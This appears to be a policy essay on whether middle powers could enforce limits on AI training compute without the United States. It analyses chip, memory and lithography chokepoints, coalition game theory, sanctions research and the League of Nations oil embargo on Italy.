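# When international limits on AI computing power can hold without the leading state

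## What a compute restriction is and who could enforce one

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Some governments and researchers want states to agree to limit the training compute used for the most advanced AI systems. The United States, which has by far the most AI computing power, may refuse to join such an agreement, or join and later leave. Whether the remaining states could keep a limit in force, and whether it would still matter, depends on the kind of limit they choose and on who holds the chips and the inputs needed to make them.

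Training compute is the product of four numbers: the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the training time in seconds, and the fraction of their top speed the chips reach in practice. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). An inspector who knows only the number of chips, their type and the running time can calculate an upper limit on the total without seeing the model or its code. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a study for a Washington think tank that wants to extend the American lead in AI, argues in its discussion of export policy that governments can control compute far more easily than algorithms or know-how, because compute is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised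 supply chain.

The case for a cap on computing power starts from the fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that developers know only one way to build powerful general AI, which is to run enormous computations, so limiting computation also limits dangerous systems. It adds that a ban in one country achieves little because developers can move to another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and would delay superintelligence until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

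The usual objection to a restriction is that rivals would carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a version of it from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which was responding to an October 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, for a prohibition on superintelligence. The think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper itself uses game theory to argue that a moratorium could serve a state's own interest, but the state with the largest lead may not see its interest that way.

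### Restraining oneself and refusing others

Under a self-restraint rule, members limit their own activities. For example, the 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence would have members cap the size of their training runs. Under a denial rule, members refuse to supply a good or service to a state outside the agreement. The American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China works this way. The United States introduced it in 2022 and, as Egan recounts, strengthened it in each of the next three years.

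If the leading state stays out, a self-restraint rule does not limit its training runs, because the rule binds only states that accept it. A denial rule, under which members withhold supplies, can still limit them if the leading state needs those supplies and cannot soon get them elsewhere. Proposals often combine the two kinds of rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have members restrain themselves and would allow economic sanctions if softer incentives fail to bring in other states.

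A restriction can also hold in two senses. It holds in compliance if members keep obeying it, and in effect if it still changes what its target can do. The American chip controls show how much the two can differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed at low numerical precision by the H100's.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI used two methods, tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and studying the dealers who resold them in China. The two resulting ranges overlap substantially, but both are wide.

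A great many chips got through while the US rule was in force, but the controls still had an effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says export controls limit Huawei's most important means of catching up. The chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has complained that his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

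The opposite case, perfect compliance with little effect, is just as possible and may be the more likely danger for a compute cap. By an estimate that Egan cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If that pace continued, a cap fixed today would after two years allow models that would have needed eight times the permitted compute at the start, even if every member obeyed the rule. A cap's effect also depends on which states join. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable AI models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in it. If every other state adopted and obeyed a cap, the largest training runs would go ahead much as before.

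### From a chip design to a data centre

A group of states with little computing power of its own might still have something the leading state needs. What that could be depends on how AI chips are made.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, also American, supply much of the remainder with chips of their own design. None of the three manufactures its own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all leading AI chips.

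TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs by projecting light through a pattern, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. In the table below, only WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* gives a complete breakdown of advanced fabrication by country. WireScreen sells corporate ownership data. Its fabrication shares are round numbers, best taken as orders of magnitude, but they agree with Stanford HAI's account of TSMC's position.

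A finished processor is of little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for this purpose by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, make essentially all of it. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung's share of the market rose from 21 to 33 per cent in a single quarter, while SK Hynix's fell from 58 to 50 per cent. This shift matters less to a coalition of states than to the companies, because most of the business moved from one South Korean firm to another.

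Another step, packaging, joins processor and memory into one unit. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch relied on this concentration when it used customs records to work out where the chips go next.

AI chips go mostly to American data centres. The largest buyers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that build data centres on the greatest scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

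| Stage | Share by country | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (share of AI compute) | United States: Nvidia over 60%, Google and Amazon much of the rest; China: Huawei, a small share | 2026 report | Stanford HAI |
| Fabrication of leading-edge AI chips | Taiwan about 90%, South Korea 6%, United States 3%, China 1% | 2025 | WireScreen |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands 100% | 2025 | WireScreen |
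| High-bandwidth memory, by firm's home country | South Korea 83%, United States 18% (rounded) | April–June 2026 | SamMobile |
| AI compute by where the chips ended up | United States 72%, China about 10%, all others about 18% | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner | Five American hyperscalers over 70%, Chinese companies just over 5% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The American share of new AI computing power has been growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that passes on Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips over the whole period but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. India, often named as a rising AI power, has 1.6 per cent of the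 world's compute, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

These shares need careful reading because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a developer in a third. Epoch's 5 per cent for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips and the computing that those companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sort supply-chain positions by the firm's headquarters and by the place of production, and warn that neither establishes government control. In their count, Swiss companies hold nine positions while Switzerland hosts one, and Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. A cap that applied only to companies headquartered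 in member states would miss foreign firms' data centres in those states, and a cap that applied only to members' territory would miss their own companies' data centres abroad.

### The dominant partner

In any restriction, the dominant partner is the state with the largest share of the restricted good, the market or the enforcement power. For AI compute, that state is the United States. It leads in chip design and installed compute, and its law covers some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. It can also cut off access to finished AI systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

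The United States does not make EUV machines, fabricates few of the most advanced chips at home and buys most of its high-bandwidth memory from South Korean firms. Park (2026) concludes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory and chip-making equipment. The United States would be just as dependent on those allies if they wanted to slow its own progress. Brookings lists optics, measuring instruments, silicon wafers and other materials among the goods that American technology needs from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises those states against using them as leverage because doing so would invite a confrontation. The allies also depend on the United States. Japan's new industrial AI project, Noetra, for example, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

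A refusal to supply inputs would also affect only future chips, and those already in American data centres would keep running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, a developer cut off from new chips would fall well short of its planned expansion within a year or two, but could still repeat the training runs it had already done.

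Some proposals must work without China as well as the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls both countries essential to a deal, but neither may be willing to initiate one. That would leave the middle powers, meaning other states with substantial economic or technological weight. *Capability club*, a European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) commentary, counts the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea among them, and estimates that the United States and China together hold around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. The middle powers therefore do little AI training that they could restrict, but they have more power to withhold what other countries need to make AI chips. Without Taiwan, which is not on ECFR's list, a coalition would control the lithography machines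 and most of the memory but not the factories that make the chips.

### Five questions for any restriction

States have tried to restrict trade and technology without their strongest member, or after losing it, several times since the 1930s. The same questions can be put to those attempts and to a limit on compute:

1. What share of the restricted good did the coalition control? For AI the answer varies enormously by stage, from less than a fifth of installed compute for all states other than the United States and China to the whole supply of EUV machines.

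2. How fast could outsiders replace what the coalition withheld? Replacement supply means goods or services from outsiders that make up the shortfall. A coalition is strongest at a chokepoint, an input that the target needs, that few suppliers make and that cannot soon be replaced. Memory may be one for China: Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. But CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, raised its share of the wider market for DRAM, the kind of memory from which firms build HBM, from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

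3. Did the outsider punish the participants? A powerful state can respond with tariffs, by withholding its own goods, or with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms for dealing with a third country that it has sanctioned.

4. Who bore the costs? When Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023 at American urging, Park notes, some in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and about harm to Japanese firms that rely on Chinese customers. A member that loses far more than its partners has a reason to leave, or to enforce the rule loosely.

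5. What did the restriction achieve? The measure is the difference between what the target did and what it would have done with free access. That second quantity is always an estimate, and governments that paid for a restriction have every reason to estimate it generously.

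## What theory and statistics say about coalitions without their largest member

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have argued over whether states can cooperate without a leader. The claim that they cannot began as a generalisation from two periods of unusually open trade and currency policies, when Britain was dominant in the late nineteenth century and America in the middle of the twentieth. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger explained the pattern by treating a stable world economy as a public good, which benefits every country, including those that do not help provide it. Most countries would therefore rather let others provide it, but a dominant state gains so much from stability that it will do so alone if it has to. The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on the leader's power to make others contribute.

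Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described the "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. In later work he argued that cooperation could outlast the leader's decline. States that expect to deal with one another for many years have a reason not to cheat, because cheating would lose them the benefits of future cooperation.

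Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader provides a shared good itself, from a coercive one, in which it makes others contribute. Both assume that the remaining states cannot act collectively, an assumption he thought likely to fail. A small group that gains enough from acting together can supply the good even if no one else contributes. He also showed that a leader's decline could leave states better off as a whole, with the gains shared more fairly. Hovi and Rasch, in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986), agreed that cooperation could survive a leader's decline but thought Snidal's argument for this was unsound, and built a different model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that a few great powers can jointly take the leader's place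 only if they have an institution that shapes their behaviour, because without one they lack trust and reliable information about each other.

This debate was about leaders in decline, whereas a leading state that refuses to join a compute agreement is still strong. It can benefit from any safety the members' restraint produces while continuing its own AI development, or it can punish them for trying to restrain it. Snidal's small group is therefore relevant only if its members would gain from acting while the strongest state does nothing.

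### How many members an agreement can keep

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a way to work out how large such a group must be. It models identical countries that each decide whether to join an agreement to restrain themselves, for example by cutting emissions of a pollutant. Suppose a cut costs the country making it 5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 2. A country that cuts alone loses 3, so it does not cut. If two countries cut together, each receives 4, which is still less than its cost of 5. If three cut together, each receives 6, so the agreement needs at least three members for them to gain.

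| Members that cut | Each member's net gain | What a member gets if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0, because the other member stops |
| 3 | 1 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 3 | 6, because the other three carry on |
| 5 | 5 | 8, because the other four carry on |

An agreement of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose its gain of 1. An agreement of four is not stable, because if one member left, the other three would still gain by cutting. The leaver would save 5 and lose only 2. In general, the stable membership is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is 5/2 here.

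With ten countries, universal cutting would give each a net gain of 15, or 150 in all. The stable agreement yields a total of only 45, with 1 for each of its three members and 6 for each of the seven outsiders. Every country would therefore prefer to be an outsider, provided that enough others join. Barrett finds that large agreements are stable only when a cut costs the country making it nearly as much as it benefits all countries combined. In a world of 150 countries, if a cut cost 149 and gave each country 1, all 150 would have to take part, and each would gain just 1.

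Members might try to keep a larger group together by threatening to stop cutting if anyone cheats. Barrett tests this threat in a repeated version of the model. After a country cheats, the others stop cutting while the offender makes amends by cutting alone. With three countries, each of the two punishers then receives 2, more than the 1 it would receive from full cooperation, so they carry out the threat. With four, each punisher receives 2, less than the 3 it would receive from full cooperation. The punishers would rather forgive the offender, so the threat does not deter a country that foresees this.

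Barrett still arrives at a membership of three after assuming that every country obeys any treaty it signs, so the result does not depend on doubts about compliance. International law can require states to comply with the treaties they join, but not to join them. An agreement can therefore have perfect compliance even when most countries have declined to enter it.

Barrett's countries are all alike, so his model cannot show what happens when the largest one stays out. Kindleberger's leader would be a country that gained more than 5 from its own cut. It would cut alone, and the others could benefit without cutting. If the largest country does not expect to gain that much, three of the others can still form an agreement, but its refusal may weaken what they achieve. When members restrict an activity, some of it moves to countries that do not, which economists call leakage. If outsiders undo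 40 per cent of each cut, the benefit to every country falls from 2 to 1.2. Four members would then each receive 4.8 for a cost of 5, so the agreement needs five. At 75 per cent, the benefit is 0.5 and the agreement needs eleven. A large outsider with room to expand is likely to cause more leakage than a small one. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, who examine the standard model of environmental agreements more closely, also find that the outsiders' choices determine how large a stable coalition can be.

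Real agreements are often larger than this arithmetic implies. Environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average, and more than three quarters have over five, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This may be partly because they require little of their members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) shows that a coalition can be large if its members cooperate only partially, doing less than would best serve their joint interest. For the same reason, a compute agreement could probably attract more members with a high cap than with a low one.

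Drafters can also set a participation threshold, so that no country has to cut until enough have joined. In the example, a threshold of three protects the first two signatories from giving up 5 to gain less than 5, but it gives a fourth country no reason to sign. Barrett notes that most treaties have more members than their thresholds require, which suggests to him that thresholds mostly help willing states to coordinate. The same would presumably apply to the 20 per cent thresholds that some have proposed for compute.

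### Kyoto and Montreal

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows that an agreement on self-restraint can take effect without the dominant country. According to Harstad, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions in its first period by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The protocol came into force in 2005, although the United States never ratified it. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused, the others could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, so Russia could decide whether the protocol took effect. Kyoto had nothing to deter countries from staying out, which Barrett sees as its crucial difference from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

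The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between its members and countries outside it. In the numerical example, joining an existing agreement costs a country 5 and brings it an extra 2, a net loss of 3. If similar restrictions imposed a trade loss of more than 3 on every outsider, each outsider would do better to join. This works only if trade with members is worth that much to the outsider and members are willing to bear their own trade losses. A coalition of small economies may be able to impose such a loss on another small economy but not on the United States.

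Trade restrictions only partly explain why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett argues that the benefit of banning ozone-depleting chemicals was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The harder tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the agreement. The United States was also a member from the beginning. Montreal is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions can bring hesitant smaller states into an agreement, but weak evidence that they could bring in a dominant partner that objects to its purpose.

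### A danger set by the largest training run

If countries responsible for half the world's emissions cut theirs by a fifth, total emissions fall by a tenth, apart from leakage to other countries. The danger that a compute cap addresses may not depend on a total in this way. If the fear is that someone will build a system that humans cannot control, the largest training run in the world matters more than the sum of all runs.

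Suppose fifty countries agree to train no model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and all of them comply, but one outsider trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run in the world is then 500 times the cap, the same size it would have been without the agreement. In Barrett's terms, the benefit of each member's cut is zero, so no number of members is enough while this outsider stays out of the agreement. Even if algorithms kept improving at the pace Egan cites, the members would need about six years to get from 10^24 FLOP what the outsider already gets.

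The conclusion is less stark if the number of developers matters as well. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6 per cent, and it falls to 2 per cent if four of them stop. In that case a cap among the followers would be well worth having, but only if they would otherwise have trained dangerous models, and few countries other than the United States and China are close to doing so. A cap could also slow the leader's developers, who might feel less pressure to hurry with fewer rivals close behind. Or it could speed them up, if they used their larger lead to attract more customers and investment. Neither possibility is a sound basis for an agreement meant to limit the largest run.

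### A product limited by its scarcest input

Under a denial rule, the coalition's share of the world's training runs hardly matters. The effect of withholding an input depends partly on whether other inputs can replace it.

Suppose every finished AI chip needs one processor and six stacks of memory, and neither can replace the other. A manufacturer with a million processors and three million stacks can finish only 500,000 chips because the memory runs out first, and more processors would not increase output. Output is the smaller of P and M/6, where P is the number of processors and M is the number of memory stacks.

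A coalition that made 5 per cent of the world's finished chips could withhold only those chips from an outsider, and other manufacturers might make up the loss. If it made all the memory, withholding it would stop the production of such chips everywhere outside the coalition once stocks ran out. If it made 80 per cent of the memory, withholding it would at first leave the outsider's manufacturers with at most a fifth of their previous supply. This is why the concentration of lithography and memory in a few countries, described in the previous section, matters to middle powers.

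The assumption of fixed proportions describes a factory well over one year, but an industry less well over ten. The outsider can build up stocks, pay other suppliers to expand, or redesign its chips to use less of the missing input. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025), a review of research on the subject, treats such substitution as one of the main factors in whether sanctions work. Coordination among the suppliers removes alternatives, but a "black knight", a country willing to trade with the target, can restore them. Iacoviello cites a model by Ghironi and colleagues in which a country facing uncoordinated sanctions simply trades more with a third country, while coordinated sanctions leave it with large losses.

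Grain is much easier to replace than a specialised machine, because one country's wheat can substitute for another's. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) applies a rule from trade theory that, for uniform and easily replaced goods, only a state or group with more than half of productive capacity can worsen the target's terms of trade. Its example of a failure is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina promised not to take advantage of it. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then began to sell more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the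 embargo three months after taking office.

The embargo failed even though the largest power was in the coalition. A denial coalition without the largest power has to be small, and its members' supply has to be hard to replace. Its one advantage over a cap is that it needs only the countries that supply the input, perhaps two or three. But each supplier also has more to gain by defecting, since a buyer that cannot get an essential part elsewhere will pay much more than a 25 per cent premium for it. The leading state can also stop the members' production if it makes another input that their industries cannot do without.

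### What a century of sanctions shows

Economic sanctions are the closest thing to a large sample of denial rules, but most differ from a compute restriction in two ways. They usually aim to make the target change a policy and end once it does, whereas a chip restriction aims to deny the target chips for as long as the restriction lasts. They also usually have a strong state behind them. The United States led more than half of the episodes in Drezner's data, so the statistics mostly measure what a leader gains by adding partners and contain much less evidence on partners acting without a leader.

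Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled 174 cases of sanctions from 1914 to 2000 in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They judged how far each target did what the states imposing sanctions wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. By this measure, about a third of the cases succeeded. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, published by Cato Unbound, Hufbauer gives the same proportion for 224 episodes and says that he and his co-authors apply "tolerant standards", under which sanctions need only contribute significantly to substantially achieving the goal.

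Others have disputed both the rate and its meaning. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) describes one camp that welcomed a success rate of 34 per cent as higher than sceptics had claimed, and another that doubted the method and questioned whether 34 per cent was impressive. Drury's *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (1998) reanalysed the data of an earlier edition and found statistical problems serious enough to affect that edition's advice to governments. Data on imposed sanctions are also biased in a way that no reanalysis can remove. Iacoviello points out that large countries in earlier decades often got what they wanted by threatening sanctions, so the sanctions they did impose were in the more difficult cases.

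Hufbauer and colleagues rated the help that the main sender received from other countries on a scale from 1 (no cooperation) to 4 (significant cooperation). The average was 2.1 for both successes and failures, but the two differed when cases were separated by goal. Successes had less cooperation than failures when senders wanted only a modest change of policy (1.5 against 1.9), but more when they wanted to weaken the target's military potential (2.9 against 2.4), which is the goal closest to that of a technology restriction. However, that category seems to include only about nine successes, judging by the percentages, and in 78 per cent of them the senders also used or threatened force or took covert action.

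The pattern is clearer for outside help to the target, which was present in 11 per cent of successes and 23 per cent of failures. Where the goal was to weaken military potential, the figures were 11 and 25 per cent. Cases with such a helper, known as a black knight, lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with fewer than six for the rest. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that causation runs both ways, since longer sanctions give the target more time to attract help. This is still the most worrying of their results for a coalition without the dominant partner. If the target is a third country, the best-equipped potential helper is outside the coalition. If the target is the dominant partner itself, it can pay for its own replacement supply.

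In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin asked how a state imposing sanctions gets others to join. In Drezner's summary, she found that the main state has to commit a lot of money and diplomatic effort to win their support. She also observed that cooperation spreads, because each state gains more from taking part when more of the others do. A coalition of middle powers would have to find that money and diplomatic effort elsewhere, and the first member's departure can lead others to leave by reducing what they gain from staying.

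Drezner tested three explanations for why cooperation appeared not to help. He used 110 cases from the earlier Hufbauer data, which ran to 1990, and left out disputes that ended in regular military force. The main sender had no partners in 61 of the cases and significant cooperation in only ten. The data supported the explanation that coalitions fall apart and targets know it. They did not support the other two, that coalitions form around unusually stubborn disputes or that the bargain holding a coalition together leaves it unable to compromise with the target.

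Drezner compared coalitions that had an international organisation's support with ad hoc ones. In ad hoc coalitions, each step up the cooperation scale went with significantly smaller concessions by the target, while in coalitions with an organisation's support, more cooperation went with larger concessions. His coefficients imply that a fully cooperative ad hoc coalition scores about 1.8 points lower on his regression's concessions scale than a state acting alone, and a fully cooperative coalition with an organisation's support about 0.5 points higher. Only 24 episodes had an organisation's support, so the harm from ad hoc cooperation is better established than the benefit of an organisation.

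Smuggling does not seem to be why targets conceded less to ad hoc coalitions, because these coalitions did almost as much damage as those with an organisation. Sanctions with significant cooperation cost the target 3.3 per cent of its national income without an organisation and 3.7 per cent with one, against about 1 per cent when the sender had no partners. Drezner concludes that the targets were waiting for members to leave. An organisation can reassure each member that the others will stay, compensate those with most to lose, and make leaving more embarrassing.

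His regressions also include a marker for sanctions led by the United States after 1945. Its coefficient is practically zero, so American leadership made no detectable difference after controlling for the other variables. One of those variables is the cost to the target, and a large economy exerts much of its influence by raising that cost. The result suggests that a coalition without the United States would not be at a disadvantage if it could impose the same costs and stay together, but both are harder without American participation.

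Later data partly contradict the earlier findings. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), Bapat and Morgan used a newer collection, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones. Their results also support an explanation for the earlier findings, which is that the advantage of multilateral sanctions depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an international institution is involved. States that make a single demand can agree on what would satisfy them. If they make several demands, the target can split the coalition by offering each state what it cares about most, unless an institution holds the states to a common position.

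Several years later, findings on most of the supposed causes of success were still mixed. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) therefore used the TIES data on both threatened and imposed sanctions to test how far the results depended on the choice of statistical model. Only two factors were consistently associated with success: the involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target. The effects of other factors depended on the model. The first result fits Drezner's finding on the value of an organisation, and the second fits the scarcest-input argument on the value of a chokepoint. However, a correlation cannot show that creating an institution would rescue a weak coalition, because states may take to institutions the disputes on which they already agree.

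Bryan Early, a political scientist who studies how outsiders undermine sanctions, distinguishes outsiders that aid the target for political reasons from those that trade with it for profit. Allies of the main sanctioning state are prominent among the profit-seekers, partly because that state hesitates to punish its friends. A coalition of middle powers would face a worse version of this problem, since the outsider most able to profit from its restrictions would be the ally that many of its members depend on for defence.

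## League of Nations sanctions on Italy, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which states had set up after the First World War to keep the peace. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, obliged members to cut trade and financial relations with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty. The United States had never joined the League, and it produced two-thirds of the world's oil, according to Brandon University's *Collective failure*, a summary of work by the historian Bruce Strang. Italy had to import oil, and the dominant producer was therefore outside the coalition.

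### What the members banned and what they left out

*Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936) reprints the five measures that a committee of League members proposed in October 1935 and governments' replies through January 1936.

| Measure | Governments applying it |
|---|---|
| No arms sales to Italy, and an end to existing bans on arms for Ethiopia | 50 |
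| No loans or credit to Italy | 48 |
| No imports from Italy, except gold and silver | 44 |
| No sales to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, tin, nickel and several metals used in alloys | 47 |
| Mutual support: buying from one another what members used to buy from Italy, and negotiating help for those that lost sales | 46 (accepted) |

Compliance was high for an agreement without the world's largest economy. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part, in Albania's case because of its alliance and trade with Italy. Switzerland did not adopt the import ban. Almost all other League members did what the committee asked.

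League members were in a strong position as buyers of Italian goods. The *Financial News* estimated that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports even if they bought more, according to *Efficacy of Trade Ban*, an October 1935 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. But the import ban worked too slowly. By Brandon University's account, it would have taken roughly a year to use up Italy's foreign currency, and Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, after seven months. British officials concluded after the war that Italy had escaped financial catastrophe by keeping its access to key commodities and winning before its reserves ran out, according to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), which draws on the historian Nicholas Mulder.

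An embargo on oil might have worked faster, but the committee left oil off the list, along with coal, steel and copper. The French delegate, Robert Coulondre, explained that an embargo on oil, steel or copper would be ineffective because League members did not fully control the supply. Italy could buy oil from any seller with a surplus, as the Soviet Union did with grain in 1980.

Spain's delegate complained that the rule barred members from selling Italy iron ore but let any country sell it finished iron and steel. That would hurt Italian foundry workers without keeping steel from the army. Coulondre replied that finished steel cost more than ore, so the ban would at least drain Italy's currency.

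On 2 November Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding petroleum, coal, iron and steel to the list in principle. Four days later the committee agreed to extend the embargo to them "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". In practice this meant waiting for the United States and other non-members. Romania and the Soviet Union, both oil exporters, accepted on that understanding. Chile's delegate objected that non-members would take over the trade that members gave up, and wanted to know their intentions before deciding. Belgium's delegate warned that Italy, which still had plenty of foreign exchange, would use the delay to build up stocks.

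### The experts' report on oil

In January 1936 the committee asked experts from eleven countries whether an oil embargo could work. The experts met from 3 to 12 February under a Mexican chairman. They defined an embargo as effective if it affected Italy's ability to meet all or most of its oil needs, and they did not consider the embargo's wider economic and political effects.

They estimated that Italy had bought about 3.8 million tonnes of oil in 1935, consumed 3.5 million and stored the other 300,000, as the Belgian delegate had feared. Together with earlier stocks, this gave Italy 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes at the end of the year and perhaps another 50,000 by the end of January, enough for two and a half to three months. Cargoes already at sea would add half a month, so even an embargo that every exporter joined would need three to three and a half months to take full effect.

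Substitutes could not fill much of the gap. Italy might save about 100,000 tonnes of petrol a year by using more alcohol and benzol, a fuel made from coal. The experts saw no way to replace a significant part of the diesel and fuel oil, which made up most of Italy's oil imports. They recommended extending any embargo to alcohol and benzol.

They also considered whether members could withhold tankers instead of oil. If Italy had to fetch all its oil from the Gulf of Mexico, its own fleet could carry between 1.75 and 2 million tonnes a year, at least half of what it used. It would need about 225,000 gross tons (a measure of ship size) of foreign tankers to carry the rest. Germany, which had left the League, had about 90,000 tons of suitable ships, and the United States had between 300,000 and 500,000 tons outside its coastal trade. American owners who sent tankers to Italy could hire replacements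 from League countries. Denying Italy the members' ships would therefore raise its costs without cutting off its supply.

| Assumption | The experts' finding |
|---|---|
| All exporting countries join the embargo | Fully effective after three to three and a half months |
| All members of the committee join, and the United States limits its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935 | Effective |
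| Only members of the committee join | Oil becomes harder and more expensive for Italy to buy, with no other effect |
| Only members of the committee deny Italy their tankers | Italy carries about half its oil itself and the rest in other countries' ships, at greater expense |

The second finding also assumed that every League exporter would take part, which was doubtful. Venezuela and the United States were the two largest oil exporters, but Venezuela sent the experts only an observer. *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American consul, reports that the draft had mentioned Venezuela's failure to apply two of the existing sanctions, and that the experts removed the passage when Venezuela's representative objected.

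### A pledge in place of membership

The experts thought the embargo could work without the United States if American oil sales to Italy did not rise above their usual level. From 1931 to 1934 the United States had supplied 6.6 per cent of the roughly 2.5 million tonnes of oil that Italy bought each year. Sales at that level, about 165,000 tonnes a year, would have met less than 5 per cent of Italy's 1935 consumption. But if League suppliers withdrew, American companies could undermine the embargo by selling more, since the American surplus available for export greatly exceeded Italy's needs.

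Such a pledge is useful only if the outsider's usual share is small, and Germany's share of Italy's coal was too large. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a working paper by the economic historian Ristuccia, estimates that Italy needed 11 million tonnes during the eight months of sanctions. It could have found about 8.6 million without League suppliers, from domestic mines, railway stocks and the 4.7 million tonnes that Germany delivered. Industry needed only 6.4 million. A League coal embargo would therefore have failed even if Germany had sold Italy no more than it did.

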